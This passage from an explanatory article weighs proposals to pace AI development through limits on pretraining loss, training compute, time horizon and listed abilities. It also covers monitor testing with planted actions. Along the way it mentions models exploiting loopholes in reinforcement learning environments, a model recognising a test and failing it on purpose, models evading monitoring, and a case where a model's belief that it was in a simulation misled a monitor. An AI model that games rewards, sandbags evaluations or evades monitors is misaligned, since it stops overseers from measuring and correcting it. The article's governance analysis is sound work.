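Kaplan thinks that shift would be dangerous in itself. If a task used in reinforcement learning has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit that pushed companies towards more reinforcement learning could slow progress but make models behave worse.

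Kaplan has an interest here, since his company would be subject to the limit, but his figures are hard to dismiss. Pachocki had already listed gains outside pretraining as a weakness of his own proposal. So a limit on loss should come with a second limit on what the finished model can do. Kaplan proposes tracking overall ability after training, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

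### Cheating, and progress saved for later

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a company could deliberately make its model's perplexity look worse. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable.

An auditor would notice an infinite score at once but might miss a subtler version. Suppose tokens containing a Z make up 1% of the test text, and the model assigns each of them a probability of one in a million. The negative logarithm of one in a million is 13.8, so this adds about 0.13 to the average. A model whose true score is 0.76 would then score 0.89, almost as poor as GPT-4, but would be nearly as useful as before.

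Manheim thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably notice blatant cheating if they could read the company's training code and data and briefly retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. They are less confident about ambiguous cases. For example, a company might switch to a training method that doesn't aim to predict the next token, and it would be hard to tell whether the company was avoiding the limit or had just found a better method.

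They also worry about what happens when a limit ends. Companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, without using them on a large model. If every six months better methods halve the computing power needed to train a model, a company that waited a year could train one as if it had four times as many chips. The methods could also leak to a company or country that never accepted the limit.

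Larsen and colleagues support the limit despite this, even in its simple form, though they would prefer one that also restricted research into better pretraining methods. A delay is harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the delay did good, and governments could lift the limit gradually. They add that further reinforcement learning may be enough to turn a current model into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a limit on loss alone would come too late.

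### Would compute or time horizon make a better limit?

Some laws already base developers' duties on the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier AI uses 10^26. Before a training run begins, a developer knows how much computing power it will need, but not what abilities the model will have. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend using computing power only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, because it is a very rough guide to risk.

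Training compute is becoming a rougher measure of capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were assuming more capable AI would come from ever larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable available. A limit on loss would at least have reflected the better methods that made this possible.

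Time horizon has the opposite strengths. METR measures it on finished models, so it includes the gains from reinforcement learning, and most people can understand the idea of a model doing 27 hours of skilled work. But a company can't measure it until the model exists. METR's figures could also be off by more than four months of progress in either direction, so two honest testers could disagree by that long about when a model crossed the limit. A model that recognises a test could also fail it deliberately.

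| Limit on | When a company knows the result | Includes gains after pretraining? | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Only if the rule counts all training | More efficient methods |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | No | More reinforcement learning, or a deliberately poor score |
| Time horizon | After training | Yes | Relying on skills that the tasks don't cover |
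| Listed dangerous abilities | After training | Yes | Relying on abilities that nobody listed |

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares prediction loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. The essay also criticizes capability indexes and time horizons. Combining several imperfect measures is a reasonable response, since a company would struggle to hide progress on all of them at once. But it also makes an agreement harder to negotiate, because each company will prefer the measures on which it looks furthest from the limit.

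Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, argued against restricting which models companies create, because companies would still accumulate better methods. He would cap computing power instead or, failing that, require delays before companies use new models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed such a delay, in which a company would wait after training a new model before using it to develop stronger AI. Kaplan thinks his measures could work alongside it. A delay wouldn't depend on anyone predicting which ability will be dangerous, and it would give testers time to examine a model before it helped build its successor. But Larsen and colleagues note that a delay also lets progress build up, because a company could accumulate capable models and put them to work all at once.

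### What would end a limit?

Stein-Perlman also doubted that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. Pachocki's proposal depends on such evidence, because his limit lasts until monitoring reaches "a certain concrete milestone".

Suppose companies agreed to wait for a monitor that misses fewer than 1% of dangerous actions. Testers could feasibly check a monitor against this standard by planting about 300 dangerous actions. If it caught all of them, they could be 95% confident that it met the standard, since a monitor that missed 1% would catch them all only about one time in twenty.

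A test that uses planted misbehaviour would show only whether monitors catch the kinds of action that testers thought to plant. It might never have included a case like that of Claude Mythos 5, whose mistaken belief that it was in a simulation also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. A milestone for monitoring would need to include unexpected cases, devised by people outside the company who have seen how earlier monitors failed. Until companies agree on a test this specific, a common limit would be a pause with no agreed way to end it, and the companies that expect to reach the limit first have the most reason to refuse it.
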